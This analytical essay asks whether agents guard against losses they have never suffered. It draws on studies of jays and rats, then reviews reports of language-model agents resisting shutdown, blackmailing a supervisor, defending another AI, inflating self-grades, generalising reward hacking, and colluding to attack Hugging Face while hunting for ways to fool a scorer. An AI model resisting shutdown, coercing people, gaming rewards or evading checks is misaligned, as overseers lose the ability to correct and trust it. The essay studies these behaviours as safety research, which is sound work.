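Western scrub-jays hide food and retrieve it later, and other jays steal it if they have seen where it is. In *Social cognition by food-caching corvids*, Clayton, Dally and Emery (2007) report that jays with experience of stealing move their food to new places once a bird that watched them has left, while jays that have never stolen do not. The experienced jays would then be protecting against a loss they have caused but not suffered.

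The experiment behind this claim used 21 hand-raised jays in three groups of seven, which differed in what they had done in an earlier study. A jay had 15 minutes to hide wax worms in a tray of sand, either in view of a jay in the next cage or with a towel blocking the view. Three hours later it got the tray back in private, along with a new tray, and could eat the worms or hide them again. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that the birds hid again.

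| Earlier experience | Watched while hiding | Hidden in private |
|---|---|---|
| Saw others hide food, then stole it (tests in California) | 44% | 6% |
| The same birds, tested again in Cambridge | 28% | 8% |
| Stole food without having seen it hidden | 44% | 9% |
| Saw others hide food, never stole it | 10% | 6% |

The former thieves mostly chose new sites for food they had hidden in view of another bird. In another test, they hid food in one tray while watched and in another while alone, and later got both trays back at the same time. They moved 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those they recovered from the other. General nervousness after being watched would have affected both trays.

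All three groups had the same experience of hiding and recovering food, so different histories of loss are an unlikely explanation. The trials did not teach the birds that watchers were dangerous either, because the worms were still in the tray each time. A critic that learns only from its own rewards would have seen no loss follow from being watched in these trials.

However, the statistical tests compared watched and private trials within each group, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. The gap between 44% and 10% is large relative to the variation among the birds, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but seven birds per group is a small sample. The Cambridge repeat in the table used the same birds, so it was not an independent replication.

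Later work gives stronger support for the finding that scrub-jays protect their hidden food than for the claim that they do so only if they have stolen from others. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* (2018) cites several studies in which scrub-jays moved food they had hidden in view of others, and reports of similar protective behaviour in ravens, Clark's nutcrackers and Eurasian jays. These parallels do not establish that a bird must have stolen first. Corvids can also learn from losing food, so a wild jay may protect its food because it has lost some before. *Caching at a distance* (2016) reports giving Eurasian jays only one hiding session per condition, because earlier studies had found that a single experience of retrieval can change how they hide food next time.

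### What could a thief have learned?

When a jay gets food by stealing, a temporal-difference critic would raise its value estimate for trays in which another bird has hidden something. If that estimate generalized by resemblance to the jay's own tray with another jay nearby, the scene would become more attractive, and the jay would have less reason to move its food. To infer "it will take mine" from "I took its food", the jay has to swap the roles and count the thief's gain as the owner's loss. A model that represents both birds could do this, but a critic with features only for birds, trays and worms would raise its estimate when it should lower it.

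That favours a model of some kind, but does not require that jays understand what others know. *After 150 years of watching* reports that the original researchers thought the jays take the other bird's perspective, while their critics Penn and Povinelli argued that the jays have learned to hide food again if another bird was watching. It adds that both accounts rely on the same experience. Penn and Povinelli's account still has to explain how stealing could teach such a rule, because a thief gets no reward for moving its own food. Perhaps stealing triggers a protective behaviour that jays already have, in which case they would not need a model of theft or to have lost food themselves. The experiment cannot exclude this.

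*Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (2012) uses a computer model to propose stress as the explanation. Its virtual birds hide more food when stressed, either because a dominant bird is watching or because they believe food has gone missing. They remember hiding sites less well if another bird watched them, so they later fail to find some of the food and believe it was stolen. The model also reproduces the result of the test with two trays, which a simpler stress account could not explain.

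The jay results give little support to the memory part of this account. In California, jays needed an average of 2.2 looks to find their first worm if they had hidden it while watched and 3.2 if they had hidden it in private. In Cambridge the averages were 3.1 and 1.5, the opposite pattern, and neither difference was significant. The two sources of stress also do not, by themselves, distinguish birds that had stolen from birds that had only watched. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (2013) tested the stress explanation directly by examining whether the theft of their food makes jays hide more, and rejected stress as the cause.

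The jay result suggests a test for the robot that the experiments on artificial agents have not included. Before the seizure, one robot could earn reward by cutting other robots' cables, and a second could do equally rewarding work that involves no cables. Neither would ever lose reward to a cut cable. If only the first robot then defended its own cable, its critic could hardly have learned this from the rewards for cutting, which were all positive.

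### Salt-deprived rats and a cue they had always avoided

The jays at least had some experience of theft. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a cue's value can change before the animal has any experience that supports the new value (*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*).

The experiment used 12 rats and three metal levers. When the first lever slid into the cage with its own sound, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever was paired with sugar water, and the third with nothing. The rats did not have to do anything to receive either liquid. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

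The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that this state is useful because laboratory food contains so much salt that the animals almost never experience a deficiency. The next day the levers came out again, but without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever as soon as it first appeared that day, although they had only known the salt as disgusting. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change significantly.

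A critic that stores one value for the lever cannot produce this result, because its estimate would stay negative until the rat had tasted the salt again and liked it. Resemblance to other cues is not enough either, since the blank lever stayed unattractive. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from the 2009 model:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of the cue's outcome, and κ represents the state of the body. In the state where the rat learned the cue, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and nothing else follows, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 7.4. κ must apply specifically to salt, because a general gain on all cues would have made the blank lever attractive too. The salt lever must therefore have called up some memory of the taste. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats used a sensory model,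 in which the lever predicts saltiness, and recalculated the value of saltiness.

The second step requires a reward function that already covers the new state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) supplies one by giving a reinforcement learner a drive that tracks how far the body is from its proper balance. Suppose the reward is the reduction in that distance, and a mouthful of salt raises the sodium level by 2. At the proper level, the salt increases the distance from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. With a deficit of 3, it reduces the distance from 3 to 1, so the reward is +2. An agent that can predict the mouthful can calculate both rewards without having tasted salt during a deficit.

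The robot's learned reward model has no such formula, and may predict a reward of 1 even when the cable is cut. A prediction could motivate the rats because their response to saltiness did not depend on recent experience of deficiency. This is compatible with Byrnes's argument that knowing a fact does not by itself make an outcome attractive, since the salt appetite linked the two.

Approaching a lever is also different from choosing an action to obtain salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats in the same unfamiliar state did not repeat actions that had produced salt until they had tasted it again. They argue that a distinctive cue explains the different results. A new aversion to technicians might therefore change what the robot approaches or avoids without making it prefer to block the door.

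The salt lever also went from bad to good, the opposite of the change that guarding requires. It became partly repulsive again when the rats' sodium returned to normal, but by then they had ample experience of disliking the salt. A closer parallel would start with a cue for something the animal had only ever enjoyed. Once a new bodily state made that thing harmful, the animal would find the cue repulsive at the first encounter.

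### What the animals did not have to learn

A rat wants to escape its first shock without any training. Jays have such a strong urge to hide things that they will hide stones, so the former thieves only had to apply an existing behavior to food another bird had seen. The rats' hormones signalled a shortage of sodium, and their brains responded without the rats having to learn what salt is for. An artificial critic has no such drives or signals unless its designers build them in or its training provides them.

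Evolution can also prepare animals for losses that no individual learns from. An animal that dies of sodium deficiency cannot learn from it, but the survivors' descendants inherit an appetite for salt. Likewise, a single robot cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown. If its designers trained many robots and copied only those still running at the end, they could produce a tendency to guard against loss that no robot had learned from a loss of its own. The dial-turning robot did not come from such selection, so its initial weights reflect only its designers' choices.

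## Observed behaviour of language-model agents

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Its weights therefore contain much more than its designers' choices. The text includes repair manuals, reports of power cuts, accounts of sabotage and many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A language-model agent is such a model connected to tools that let it run programs or send messages. From pretraining, it could know what a technician might do to a reward circuit even if no technician had ever come near its own.

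In the problem of the two laboratories, the model, like the robot, has no data on what technicians do in its own laboratory. But it has read about what technicians do in others, so it can estimate how likely interference is. By Byrnes's distinction between knowing and wanting, this knowledge doesn't give the model a reason to prevent interference. The model has also read about machines that accept repairs, and about people who think machines should accept them.

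A language model doesn't usually see its reward. In training, a program or another model scores the finished answer, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights. A participant in one online forum discussion argued that this makes reward harder to learn as a goal than things that appear in the model's input. A model may still infer that something is scoring it.

### Valuing what a model has only read about

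Participants in another forum discussion considered whether agents that judge plans with their current value function would refuse to tamper with their reward. One replied that it depends on what the value function has learned. This participant was willing to bet that a value function initialized with the weights of GPT-3, an early large language model, would give a high rating to typing a command said to make the agent feel amazingly good, even though the agent had never typed it. The agent would be more tempted if training had taught the model to predict rewards and the command actually produced them.

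By similar reasoning, a description of a threat, such as a technician cutting off everything good, should get a low rating. However, pretraining provides only features, and a critic also needs an output, trained on rewards, that converts those features into an estimate of return.

The linear critic kept a low value for technicians after the seizure because they had disrupted its earlier work. A pretrained model could plausibly have a broader feature that responds to any sign that something is about to go wrong. If the agent lost reward before the seizure when programs crashed and when a grader rejected its answers, this feature would acquire a negative weight. A technician reaching for the cable would then activate the same feature and get a low value, even though technicians had not caused the earlier losses. Without such losses, the weight would still be at its starting value.

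So the forum argument can extend to threats, but probably only if the agent has some experience of failure. Pretraining would make that experience more useful because it can group a technician with very different kinds of setbacks. The grouping could also go wrong. A cheerful notice about a routine upgrade might not activate the feature even if the upgrade ended the reward, while a villain in a film playing in the laboratory might activate it. The forum participant offered a bet but no experiment. An experimenter could test for these errors by describing the same interference in friendly, neutral and alarming words.

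### Training without a critic

Many language models have no critic to which this argument could apply. GRPO, the method that came up in connection with forgetting, compares several attempts at the same prompt. According to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), it uses the return of each whole episode, so it cannot estimate the value of a particular state or work out which step in an episode earned the reward. *AGPO* (2026) gives the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

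A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model meets a technician in each of four attempts at a task. In the first three it guards the reward channel and receives a reward of 1, and in the fourth it ignores the technician and receives 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first three attempts each have an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth has an advantage of about −1.73. Training makes everything the model did in the first three attempts more likely, including anything irrelevant it wrote.

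If the technician is harmless in all four attempts, every reward is 1, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of 0. False alarms therefore do not change a habit of guarding, but they gradually remove the low value a critic gives to technicians. The advantages are also 0 if the model ignores the technician in all four attempts and loses its reward each time, because GRPO can learn from a loss only if another attempt in the group earned a higher reward.

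GRPO's full objective also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning. With pinned reward, only this part of the objective can still change the weights, and it would slowly pull the model back towards the reference. A habit of guarding that the model learned through reinforcement learning would then fade, but a habit from pretraining would remain, because the reference model has it too. If the designers set the penalty to zero, both habits would stay.

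A language-model agent has no value estimates that an experimenter could examine for protective motivation. The nearest substitutes are the probabilities it gives to different actions and the reasoning it writes before acting, often called its chain of thought. A high probability of guarding could just be a habit. The model can mention an expected loss in its written reasoning, which the robot's critic could not do, but that reasoning may not have determined the action.

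### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models control of a reward channel. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, solve single-digit arithmetic problems and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

- Control: an external measure of accuracy sets the reward.
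- Honest: the model also grades its own answer, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

The honest condition is a good control for the selfgrade condition because both use the same grading prompt. Any extra inflation in the selfgrade condition must therefore come from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 under selfgrade while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under selfgrade and about 0.55 in the honest condition, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap under selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can control its reward and still do the task.

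This comes close to a seizure with pinned reward, but Africa and Ting did not test whether the models would protect their access to the grading. Nobody threatened to take that access away, and the models had no action that could have prevented its loss. Africa and Ting's theory also excludes the problem, because it assumes that the manipulating action is available in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to protect. Under that assumption, they prove that manipulating the reward beats working on the task by at least 1 − r, where r is the highest expected reward per step from honest work.

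The training method would also have made protection hard to learn. Each update compared the current round's reward with a running average of past rewards and ignored later rounds, so the model had no more reason to protect the next round's reward than an agent with γ at 0. The running average is a kind of critic that gives every situation the same value, so it would be as high when a person was about to replace the grader as when the room was empty. If the average starts at 0.2 when the rewards jump to 0.95, and each round moves it a tenth of the way towards the current reward, the difference shrinks from 0.75 to about 0.004 in 50 rounds.

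### Tests of shutdown

Most experiments on interference with language models concern shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews one in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched it off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

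An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

The Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. The model disabled the shutdown script in 39% of trials when it had received only a warning, and in 2.56% when it had a clear instruction to allow the shutdown. In a different test, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to. That is easier to explain as single-mindedness about a task than as concern for its own survival.

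Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this explanation. Thorstad reports that when the team told three models exactly how to carry out the shutdown, their resistance disappeared. It did not return when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. The team also moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. If the models had resisted mainly to keep running, finishing the problems should have made little difference.

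Some models may also have treated the shutdown message as possibly part of the challenge. With the original instructions, Gemini's output raised this possibility in about a third of its non-compliant trials.

A commenter on the forum where the team published its results objected that a model's obedience to a clear instruction does not show that it lacks the reasoning behind resistance, since it may see that staying on would help with its task but give the instruction more weight. A team member replied that a motive that lasts only as long as the task in the prompt is much less worrying than one that persists across situations. A researcher on the original tests agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

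The difference between valuing task completion and valuing reward matters even more once the reward channel has been seized. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its maths problems would probably go on protecting that work after the seizure, because pinning the reward would not finish the problems. It might let a technician restore the reward dial if the repair did not interrupt its work. These shutdown tests cannot separate the two motives, because task completion and reward go together in ordinary training and a shutdown threatens both.

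Thorstad adds that the study by Schlatter and colleagues covers one kind of task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that when models were instructed to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophes from the study. They are weaker objections to the narrower claim that some models act to prevent a shutdown they have only been told about.

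### Resistance without an unfinished task

Task completion explains some other results less well. In a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Thorstad also describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic also tried a version with no explicit goal, in which the replacement would have the same priorities as the model. Most of the models tested still blackmailed the supervisor. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the supervisor or reasoned that their removal must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including the models' distrust of the set-up itself.

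According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford asked agents to switch off another AI system, and in 38.3% of cases the agents tried to prevent the shutdown. Some appealed to a right of self-defence, and one called the shutdown attempted murder because the other system would lose data tied to its identity and memory. Resistance was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final.

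Here the agents went against their assigned task, and the operation at risk was not their own. Arguments about murder and self-defence presumably come from human writing, so this is perhaps the clearest sign that pretraining can supply a reason to interfere as well as knowledge of how. It also shows that such behaviour can have little to do with reward. The wording of a test may contribute too. One forum commenter suggested that telling a model to "allow itself" to be shut down evokes stories about AI systems that rebel, but then noted that the phrase seemed to make little difference in practice.

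IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports a milder case from ordinary use, which OpenAI disclosed. An internal model working as a research assistant read in a workplace chat that an update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it completed the move to the new system by itself. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, did not count this as misalignment, but said that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The model's actions fit a concern for continuing the work at least as well as a concern for itself.

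### Whether reward hacking spreads

A model could also come to guard its reward channel because its general character has changed. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward function to get reward without doing what the designers intended. A model that learns to reward hack by cheating on coding tests may generalize from "I cheat on tests" to "I work against the people who test me". It may then sabotage a repair of the flaw without having estimated how much reward it would lose.

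In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tested whether learning to hack rewards leads to other misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of reward hacking and compared it with a version that had not learned to hack. Both scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. On the same prompts, an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona was more active in the hacking model than in the comparison model, but less active than in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers also tested for deception, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviours.

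The result supports at most a limited spread, and it does not include sabotage of a repair or a shutdown. The internal feature's increased activity could be an early sign of a wider change, but it does not by itself show a change in behaviour. A test of how the hacking model values threats would need to give it something to lose. Otherwise, a hostile act would be evidence of the model's character rather than of how it values threats.

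### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence. Many had a task that was accidentally impossible to solve as intended.

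The best evidence on their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it recorded every motive they expressed:

| Expressed motive | Agents out of 100 |
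|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR cautions that AI agents made these classifications and that its staff had no time to check them closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made the classifications, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident.

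The agents were therefore mostly trying to get a passing score they did not have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode, which fits many of these agents. But some risked their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is only weak evidence of altruism, because an agent that expects to fail gives up little. However, other agents also shared what they had learned with no clear benefit to their own task.

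One part of the incident does resemble guarding against an unseen threat. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They held back because they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and disqualify cheats. They then spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

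The check did not exist, so no agent could have lost a score to it during these runs. The agents learned about it by reading and planned around it, which a critic trained only on pinned reward cannot do. They may have lost reward to similar checks in earlier training, but METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The agents may have combined what they had already learned about getting caught with a new fact from the paper.

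### Pinned reward, loss and protection

The table compares the cases on the three points that matter for the robot with the dial. Most of the models were not in training when the researchers tested them, so no reward channel was in use.

| Case | Was reward pinned? | Had the model experienced its loss? | What did it protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading (Africa and Ting) | Nearly, on summaries | Low grades had brought low reward, but nobody interfered | Nothing |
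| Shutdown during maths problems (Thorstad) | No | Unknown | Mainly the task |
| Blackmail over replacement (Thorstad) | No | Unknown | Its own operation, for mixed reasons |
| Shutdown of another agent (*ИИ иска право на самозащита*) | No | Unknown | The other agent |
| Research assistant at OpenAI (IT之家) | No | Unknown | Probably the continuity of its work |
| Spread of reward hacking (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) | No | Not tested | Nothing |
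| Attack on Hugging Face (METR) | No | Unknown | A score it hoped to get |

None of these cases combines pinned reward, no earlier loss and a threat to the reward itself. The many unknowns in the third column would be hard to resolve for commercial models. Their training includes huge numbers of episodes, and in some of them a crash or a time limit must have ended a task early and prevented the model from getting its reward. Such a model has already lost reward through interruption, even if no technician has ever interrupted it.

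The self-grading experiment would be the easiest to extend. Each episode would need several questions, and training would have to count later rewards, so that the model had future reward to lose. Once the model's grades had settled at the maximum, it would read a message saying that an external grader was about to take over. It could then approve the change or object to it. The model from the honest condition would get the same message. Both models could still answer questions after the change, so neither would have reason to object if it only wanted to complete the task. If only the self-grading model objected, the likely cause would be its control of the reward. A second message, about an equally unfamiliar change that did not affect grading, would show whether the model objected to change in general.
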